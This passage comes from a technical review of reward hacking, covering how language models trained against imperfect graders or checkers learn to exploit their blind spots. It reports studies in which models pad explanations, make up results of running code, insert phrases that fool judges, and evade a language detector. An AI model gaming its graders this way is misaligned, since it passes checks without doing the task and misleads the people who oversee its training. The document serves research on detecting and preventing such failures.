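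This definition depends on whether a bad step exists, even if training never takes it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive. Its alternative, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a corrector, the natural reference policy is to leave every label unchanged. Raising accuracy from 80% to 83% is then not reward hacking, even if 90% was possible.

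### Small average error, large loss

People usually judge a learned grader by its average error on held-out data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows what this average leaves out. Let L be the grader's mean squared error on the distribution of outputs used to train it. For any policy,

gap between proxy reward and true reward ≤ C · √L.

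The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the grader's training data. Each output in that data has a ratio, which is how often the policy now produces it divided by how often it appears in the data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the data. It equals 1 if the two frequencies match for every output, and grows quickly when the policy favours outputs that were rare in the data.

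Suppose a grader scores outputs 0 or 1 and is right except on one kind of wrong output, which it always accepts. If these outputs make up 1% of its training data, its mean squared error is 0.01. The table gives the bound and the actual gap as a corrector produces more of these outputs.

| Share of the corrector's outputs in the blind spot | C | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
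| 10% | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a grader with 99% accuracy gives full marks to a corrector that is always wrong. The grader and its measured error are the same in every row.

The same example shows the difference between training error and *regret*, here the true reward lost by training on the grader instead of on the truth. Training on the truth would have made the corrector always right. If training on the grader takes the corrector to the last row, the regret is 1, the largest possible, even though the training error is 0.01. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret itself. The bound depends on the same two quantities, the grader's remaining error on human-labelled data and a coverage factor. The coverage factor has no upper limit if the labelled data contain too few of the outputs that the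 trained model prefers.

Tang and colleagues' bound also requires the grader's training data to include every output the corrector can produce. If any output is missing, C is infinite and the bound gives no protection. They show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for a change in the items and one for a change in how the model responds to them. Moving a corrector from chest scans to brain scans therefore adds to the risk even before training changes the corrector.

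A bound on a grader's worst error would be much stronger than a bound on its average error. John Wentworth, commenting on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that if a proxy is within ε of the true reward on every output, the output that maximises the proxy has a true reward within 2ε of the best. Wentworth concluded that Goodhart's law concerns failures of generalisation, where the proxy stops being even roughly right, and not failures of approximation. This guarantee is empty for a grader that marks answers right or wrong, because accepting a single wrong answer makes ε equal to 1.

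### Why the true reward often rises first

Training against an imperfect grader often helps before it does harm. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the policy a point inside a many-sided solid. A reward is a direction, and the further a point lies in that direction, the more reward its policy earns. The directions of the proxy reward and the true reward are separated by an angle θ.

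Training roughly follows the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. In the interior of the solid, it can move in the proxy's own direction, and the true reward also rises if θ is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, because no action can have a negative frequency. It must then follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face forces another turn. The proxy gains less per step after every turn, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes a turn that lowers the true reward more likely the longer training continues.

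For a corrector with three possible outputs, the solid is a triangle. Suppose the grader gives 0.8 to the correct label, 1 to a convincing wrong label and 0 to an obviously wrong one, and the corrector starts by outputting each a third of the time. Along the steepest path, the probabilities of the correct label and the convincing error both rise, the convincing error's twice as fast, until the obvious error's probability reaches zero. Accuracy has then risen from 33% to 44%. After that, the corrector can earn more only by replacing correct labels with convincing errors, so accuracy falls to zero while the proxy reward rises from 0.91 to 1.

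Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in thousands of small randomly generated tasks, including grid mazes and branching trees, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The drop was less likely when θ was small.

Their account also gives a rule for when to stop. Given an upper limit on θ, training should end as soon as

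proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

Beyond that point, at least one true reward compatible with the limit would start to fall. In the triangle, θ is about 71° and the threshold is 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 0.75 on the first leg and 0.14 on the second, so the rule stops training exactly at the turn, where accuracy peaks.

In tests, the stopping rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the task. This is because it has to stop for any true reward that might be falling, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also fails if the true reward lies further from the proxy than the limit on θ allows. In the worst case, the result can then be as bad as with no stopping at all.

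Commenters on the blog post pointed out that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, although a real agent encounters only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore look close on everything people have observed and still be far apart by this measure. One of the researchers agreed that many familiar cases of Goodhart's law are of this kind, and said the results are mainly useful for methods that can estimate the distance during training. Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent through this solid. The geometry explains why the true reward can rise and then fall, but nobody can yet use it to predict when the fall will begin for a particular corrector.

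### Rare mistakes of enormous size

A grader that scores outputs between 0 and 1 can overrate an output by at most one point. Reward models often have no such limit, so a few huge errors can outweigh everything else. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects against this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and find that the answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

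Suppose the grader overrates a certain output by t points. A corrector that produces this output with probability 1/t raises its average reward by about 1 point, whatever t is. The KL penalty depends on how rare the output was originally. If its original probability was 1/t² (a heavy tail), the KL divergence is 0.036 for t = 100 and only 0.0008 for t = 10,000. If its original probability was e^(−t) (a light tail), the KL divergence is 0.94 and 1.00 for the same values of t. With a heavy tail, the corrector can therefore gain the same extra point with almost no penalty by producing rarer outputs that the grader overrates more.

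Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting one. They behave normally nearly all the time, so the labels stay about as good as before training even though the average reward is much higher.

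If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The proof also requires the proxy reward to vary continuously. Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice, and that some natural ways of relaxing it make the result false.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without independence. In the first, quality and error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c. When one selects for very high scores, the part of the score that reflects real quality approaches

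(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the regressional example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the fraction positive, so true quality keeps rising. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so the corrections with the highest scores are worse than average. Such a grader makes large errors, mostly in favour of bad corrections.

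In their second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is low. Selecting for high scores then drives true quality to its minimum. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does harm rather than merely being useless, as in the weak form.

The heavy-tail effect can't arise when rewards have an upper limit, as when an answer key or a set of tests gives 0 or 1. For learned reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that the larger model overrates. If a policy produced the best one they found 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35, which is large, and its reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered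 a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it could have missed a heavier tail. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high reward exist, and ordinary training might not find them.

### How accepted errors multiply

A different mechanism applies when rewards are 0 or 1. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin study a checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of the model's outputs that the checker accepts, and let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong (the hacked share). Accuracy is p(1 − q), but the average reward is p, which doesn't depend on q.

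Training always raises p in their model, which pushes accuracy up. If q rises too, it pushes accuracy down. Their Proposition 3.1 states that reward hacking occurs exactly when, at some moment in training,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the accuracy lost because accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the checker accepts more outputs.

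Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for q to grow. Each group of outputs has an arrow, the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call the arrows c for correct outputs, e for accepted errors and r for rejected outputs. The hacked share grows if and only if

(e − c)·(c − r) + q·‖e − c‖² > 0.

The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. This could happen if a confident tone separates accepted from rejected critiques and the wrong critiques are the most confident. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it holds errors back. The second term is *hack bias*, which is never negative. It arises because accepted errors influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs. Their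 influence grows with that share as long as the arrows stay the same.

The simplest case has one item and three possible outputs, one of each kind. The model has an adjustable number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of its number. Here the leakage term is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows exactly when q is above one half, meaning that the accepted error is already more common than the correct output.

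When two outputs earn the same reward, training still reinforces the more common one more often, because the model samples it more often. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that something similar happens even when the grader correctly scores the better output higher. In its example, a second-best response starts out twice as likely as the best one, and its lead grows at first while the average reward rises.

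The table applies the equations to three starting points. The last two columns give rates of change per unit of training time.

| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share q | Direction of q | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | falling | +0.0950 | +0.0630 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | rising | +0.0950 | +0.0320 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.78 | rising | +0.0134 | −0.0048 |

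The reward rises in every row. In the second row, accuracy still improves while the hacked share grows, because many rejected outputs remain for training to replace. In the third row, few rejected outputs remain, and about a quarter of the accepted error's growth comes at the expense of the correct output.

The second row can also turn into something like the third. If the equations are run forward from the second row, accuracy rises from 20% to a peak of about 28%, when the checker accepts roughly 85% of outputs, and then declines. Someone who checked accuracy early in training would therefore think that training was working.

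### Random mistakes and repeated ones

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory with a much more optimistic conclusion about the same kind of training. Let J be the share of correct outputs that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. In this theory, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong shrinks towards zero if J is positive and grows towards 100% if J is negative. A checker that rejects 20% of correct outputs and accepts 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, so its errors slow learning but don't change the end result.

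The two theories make different assumptions about mistakes. Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong output is equally likely to be accepted, so repeating one error earns no more on average than making any other, and less than a correct output. In the three-output example, the checker instead accepts the same wrong output every time.

In the second row of the table, 0.8 of the outputs are wrong. The checker accepts all the correct outputs, along with wrong ones that make up 0.3 of the total, so J is 0.625 and the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict steady learning. As training replaces rejected errors with accepted ones, J shrinks to about 0.2 by the time accuracy peaks. Accuracy then falls even though J never becomes negative. If some wrong outputs always pass, a checker's overall error rates aren't enough to tell whether training is safe.

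In label correction, graders that are themselves trained models tend to make the same mistake on similar items, which can mislead training more than random errors do. A human annotator who mislabels one photograph in ten at random may therefore be a safer source of reward than a model that is wrong only about huskies.

### What the conclusions rest on

The results on hack bias and leakage assume that the checker accepts every correct output. Without that assumption, Proposition 3.2 still holds among accepted outputs, where c stands for the correct outputs that the checker accepts. But total accuracy can also fall even while accepted errors become rarer, because correct outputs that the checker rejects earn no reward and training can make them less likely. The theory of Rad and colleagues already allows for such rejections, and in it they slow learning but don't reverse it as long as J stays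 positive.

Moya, Thornley and Lin also assume exact gradients, as if training took infinitely small steps, each calculated from every possible output. Real training uses samples, finite steps and often a KL penalty, any of which can change the path training takes. The exact conditions then no longer hold, but the same pattern can still occur. The researchers trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace a string of digits according to a rule, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

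The threshold of one half is less general because it is specific to the example with three separate outputs, where nothing the model learns about one output carries over to another. When outputs share features, learning can carry over between them, and this leakage can raise or lower the threshold. In a simulation with shared features, accuracy rose along with the reward when the hacked share started at 10%. When the share started at 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

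All of these dynamics also assume a fixed grader. If someone adds tests or retrains the judge during training, acceptance and the hacked share can jump without any change in the corrector, and the equations restart from a new point. The results on hackability and coverage don't depend on a particular training method or exact gradients, because they compare policies regardless of how training reached them. So they can't show which of the possible failures a given training run will produce.

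## Which grading errors do the most damage in experiments?

In theory, a corrector loses accuracy when it can keep repeating an error that the grader accepts. Experiments mostly support this. Random grading errors usually slow improvement, while errors with a pattern that the agent can learn to reproduce may halt or reverse it, even when they are rare at first. Most of these experiments train language models on maths or programming problems, not label correction.

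### How the true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Following the true reward throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons and then graded a language model's answers.

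The researchers optimised against these graders by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the gold score rose and then fell while the grader's own score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

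Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. Under these formulas, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak's distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More training comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL distance. Surprisingly, an agent five times larger did not exploit the grader sooner, as its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

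Gao and colleagues note that independent, bell-shaped noise, as in regressional Goodhart, cannot produce this fall. The fall therefore suggests either noise that isn't bell-shaped or errors with a pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But the OpenAI experiment varied the size of the grader and its training data, not the kind of mistake the grader made, and it used another model's scores as the true reward.

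### Seven faulty graders and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter language model explains the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all. For each decision, the program lists every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that determines the decision whatever values the other features take, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set.

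The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall, R, is how much of one such reason the explanation covers. If three features settle a decision, an explanation citing exactly those three scores 1. Adding five irrelevant features lowers its precision to 3/8 and its score to 0.55. The task resembles a critic's because it requires the right reasons as well as the right verdict.

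The researchers then spoiled the exact grader in seven ways:

- *Decision only* checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- *Sufficiency* checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision.
- *Recall only* drops precision from the score.
- *Noise* misreads each feature, as cited or not cited, with a fixed probability.
- *Merged features* treats related features as interchangeable.
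- *Missing rule* uses a copy of the policy that lacks one rule.
- *Language-model judge* has a model decide which features the explanation cites.

Before training, they audited the graders on prepared explanations. Some explanations were exact, and others were incomplete, padded with irrelevant features or wrong about the decision. The main measure was selection error, the probability that a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each grader scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

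They then trained the model for 150 steps with each grader while the exact grader scored every output. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | True reward after training | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
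| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Merged features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Missing rule | 0.023 or 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

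Two graders produced reward hacking in the strict sense. In the first run with the sufficiency grader, its scores on held-out requests averaged 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The agent had learned to pad its explanations, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the problem. The recall-only grader failed in the same way, giving a score of 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692. A critic rewarded for mentioning the real error and not penalized for false complaints would have the same incentive.

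Grading only the decision gave the agent little to learn from, because nearly every explanation already named the right decision. All attempts at a request therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. This grader had the worst selection error, but it did less damage than the sufficiency grader because it soon stopped changing the agent.

Random noise weakened the training signal. When the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, it misread at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the true reward ended below its starting point. The outcome also depended on the training program. In a 15% run with no limit on the size of each update, the true reward fell to 0.083.

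The remaining three graders did little or no harm. The grader with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but mostly in the right order, and this training method only compares attempts with one another. The language-model judge at first scored too generously, giving 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. Its low selection error suggested otherwise, and the agent trained with it did as well by the end of training as the exactly graded agents.

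### What replicated and what did not

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results in a formula. Damage is the true reward lost relative to exact grading, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps with any effect:

damage ≈ β · s · u,

with β = 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With the table's selection error of 0.208 and 82 effective steps out of 150, the formula gives 0.21 for the first sufficiency run, which actually lost 0.20. For the decision-only grader it gives 0.08, half the actual loss. The researchers explain the difference in β by what the agent can learn. An optimistic grader can reward a bad habit within the agent's reach, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good work.

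They fitted this formula after the training runs, so its close match to those runs is weak evidence. They later repeated the experiment with a rewritten training program, two models and various settings, which was a better test. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The agent padded its explanations every time. Optimistic graders again did more harm per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2 (uncertainty range 1.0 to 10.5), compared with 2.3 before.

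The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency grader averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones, and both values of β were much smaller. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision, longer training and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for the difference. The agent's starting ability did affect the damage. One model showed almost none when it started at 0.672, but clear damage when more supervised training had raised its start to 0.764. Their audit therefore helps predict the kind of failure, but not how bad it will be.

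They also tested the trained models on 14 real access policies. The agent trained with the sufficiency grader still cited nearly everything. Its precision tied for the lowest among the models compared, but its combined score was the highest, because citing everything lowers that score only a little on those policies. So a single overall score can hide a learned exploit even when the score is exact.

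### How much noise can training tolerate?

The damage from 15% noise in this experiment seems to contradict other work. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs while deliberately reversing some of the test results. The model's score stayed within 1 point of normal training with up to 20% of the results reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

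This tolerance depends on how the researchers added the noise. In the main experiment, they reversed the grades of all attempts at a problem together. If this happens to a share p of problems, the average training signal is 1 − 2p times the normal one. When p is 20%, the signal is 60% as strong and still points in the right direction. Reversing the grades of individual programs instead scrambles the order within each set of attempts. At a rate of 10%, reversing individual grades lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing whole sets lowered it to 89.1%.

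The noise was also redrawn each time a problem came up, so no wrong program kept earning reward. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial noise does not represent lasting blind spots. When they used language models as judges instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after true performance began to fall. These were single runs, but the results fit exploitation of the judge better than random noise.

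Earlier work reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to maths problems came within 5% of one trained on right answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

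A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset. Training on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers led to accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on right ones did, and no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Human errors also did harm. In a sample of 600 database queries written by annotators, 62% needed correcting, and models trained on the uncorrected version scored 5% to 12% lower than those trained on the corrected version.

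The two papers therefore studied different errors. Under 20% random reversal, a right answer still earns reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With a wrong answer key, the right answer never earns reward and one particular wrong answer always does. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's dataset also came from the model they were training, so the model already tended to produce them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, resolves the dispute in the same way.

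At low error rates, the results are close. The table also includes *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of natural errors that compared training on weak software tests with training on repaired ones for the same 250 tasks. The results are given as Gupta and Joshi report them.

| Error | Same error every time? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts at a problem reversed, 20% (Plesner and colleagues) | No | Less than 1 point lost |
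| Individual programs reversed, 10% (Plesner and colleagues) | No | 3.6 points lost |
| Model's own wrong answers as the key, 10% (Zhu and Kang) | Yes | 1.5 points lost |
| Model's own wrong answers as the key, 100% (Zhu and Kang) | Yes | 9.8 points lost |
| Weak tests that accept some wrong programs (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) | Yes | Training reward 8.4 points too high, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |

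The last row shows that a lasting error is not necessarily harmful. The tests accepted the same wrong programs throughout, but the model did not produce more of them over 800 steps.

Random noise is not always safe either, and nobody has established a level that is safe in general. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 72% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without reversals, while another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In a different study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

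### Errors with a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of systematic errors. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker had no faults, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

Systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

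Systematic acceptances were worse, but how much worse depended on which pattern the checker accepted. One faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". In Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for normal training. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still work through the problem. The "python" model learned to write code and then make up the result of running it, so each reward reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers.

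Egashira and colleagues repeated this with many three-word phrases. Two properties of a phrase, both measured before training, explained much of the result. One was how often the model already used the phrase. The other was what they call conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse outputs containing the phrase are than the average attempt.

| | Outputs with the phrase are better than average | Outputs with the phrase are worse than average |
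|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | The phrase spreads, and accuracy levels off too low | The phrase tends to die out and does no harm |

A checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much damage its errors did. One checker accepted answers within a range above and below the correct number. Restricting it to errors on one side halved the range and reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start, but made the final result worse. The one-sided range rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating, whereas the two-sided range did not favor drift in either direction.

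Accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another study they cite, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with phrases such as "Thought Process:", and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase.

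### Can the agent produce the wrong answer?

A wrong answer key can mislead an agent only if the agent sometimes gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it can't. When the label is inactive, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When it is active, attempts that match it are rewarded, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

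In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the difference is one of degree. If the model gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, that answer will appear in about 8% of sets of eight attempts. If the model gives it half the time, it will appear in nearly all of them.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 maths problems and replaced some of the answers. For inactive labels, they used strings the model was unlikely to write, and for active labels, they used wrong answers it had just given. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six maths tests and 27.7 on three tests in other subjects.

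| Share of labels wrong | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The model improved a great deal with 90% inactive labels, even though it had only 80 usable problems, but ended up worse than before training with 90% active labels. At 50%, the two kinds of label gave almost the same maths score, though the gap in the other subjects was already 8 points.

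Almost every wrong label is active for a corrector that chooses among a few classes. A corrector that labels animals can easily output "wolf", whereas a maths model may never produce the particular wrong number in an answer key. Experiments with open-ended answers may therefore underestimate the harm that wrong answer keys do in label correction.

### Does the same exploit work on many items?

An agent uses the same weights for all its decisions, so what it learns on one item affects the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a tiny model that multiplies single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer at every step. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the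 number of accepted errors constant.

Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, training cut this share to 2.5%, and 97.4% of all answers were right. When all 64 problems shared one accepted error, the share averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy was 84.0%. Final shares in the ten shared-error runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At the next higher learning rate, the shared error became more common in all ten runs.

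This happens because all the problems update the same weights. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The growth condition for accepted errors includes the same kind of leakage, but here it passes between problems. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the effect vanished, and accuracy stayed at about 96% even with a fully shared error.

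As a rough rule, the shared weights push a wrong answer up when

share of its probability on problems that accept it > share of all outputs that the checker accepts.

Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on all 64 problems and the checker accepts it on 32. The left side of the rule is then 0.5. The effect pushes the error's frequency up while the checker accepts less than half of the model's outputs and down once it accepts more than half, so the same error can become more common early in training and less common later. The rule covers only one of several effects of similar size, and Li, Pandey and Chen do not claim that it predicts the final result.

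Their most practical experiment compared two fixes for a checker built to accept one error common to all problems and one specific to each problem. Both fixes removed the same number of errors, but removing the common error led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the problem-specific ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points. The checker's own reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it did not show which fix had worked better.

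This might explain some of the conflicting results on larger models, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis, since their model has about 100,000 parameters and they planted the errors themselves. Weak software tests accept different wrong programs for different tasks, whereas an opening phrase that fools a judge works on every question. A blind spot about huskies falls between these two cases, because the label "wolf" earns a false reward on every husky but not on cats or other dogs.

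### Accepted errors or rejected correct answers?

The results so far suggest that accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, according to Arunkumar and colleagues, when it added random errors of both kinds during training on GSM8K.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing random errors with learnable ones. An agent can learn to pad its explanations if the grader favors padding, but it can't learn to trigger a random acceptance. Experiments with random noise therefore leave out the main danger of accepted errors, which is that the agent can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

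Rad and colleagues also used random errors but got the opposite result. Their programming experiments, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, included two checkers with the same J, which is the share of right outputs a checker accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Final accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were rejections of right outputs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% for a perfect checker.

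The agent's accuracy may explain some of this. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 20% of right answers. If the agent is right 80% of the time, this makes 16 of every 100 grades wrong, while wrongly accepting 20% of wrong answers would make only 4 wrong. If the agent is right 10% of the time, the figures are 2 and 18. Wrong rejections should therefore add more noise than wrong acceptances on easy tasks, and less on hard ones. GSM8K is easy for many current models, but this explanation remains untested.

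Plesner and colleagues also separately varied the rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones, but their design could not distinguish the effects. They applied each kind of error to all attempts at a problem together. The attempts then all get the same reward, 0 when right answers are rejected and 1 when wrong answers are accepted, so the model learns nothing from them.

Rejecting correct answers does harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers rejected by a rule-based maths checker were correct. Fixing these mistakes raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. An agent can often avoid such rejections by changing the format of its answers, but if the grader rejects every correct answer on a class of items, accuracy on that class cannot improve.

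A blind spot usually combines both errors. If a grader labels every husky a wolf, it rejects "husky" and accepts "wolf" for the same photograph, so the agent loses its reward for the right answer and gains one for a particular wrong answer. A wrong answer key has the same effect, and the agent can easily produce the wrong label.

### Graders that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. This makes it an obvious grader for critics, which have to locate errors as well as detect them. But its training labels often come from an automatic method that makes both kinds of mistake.

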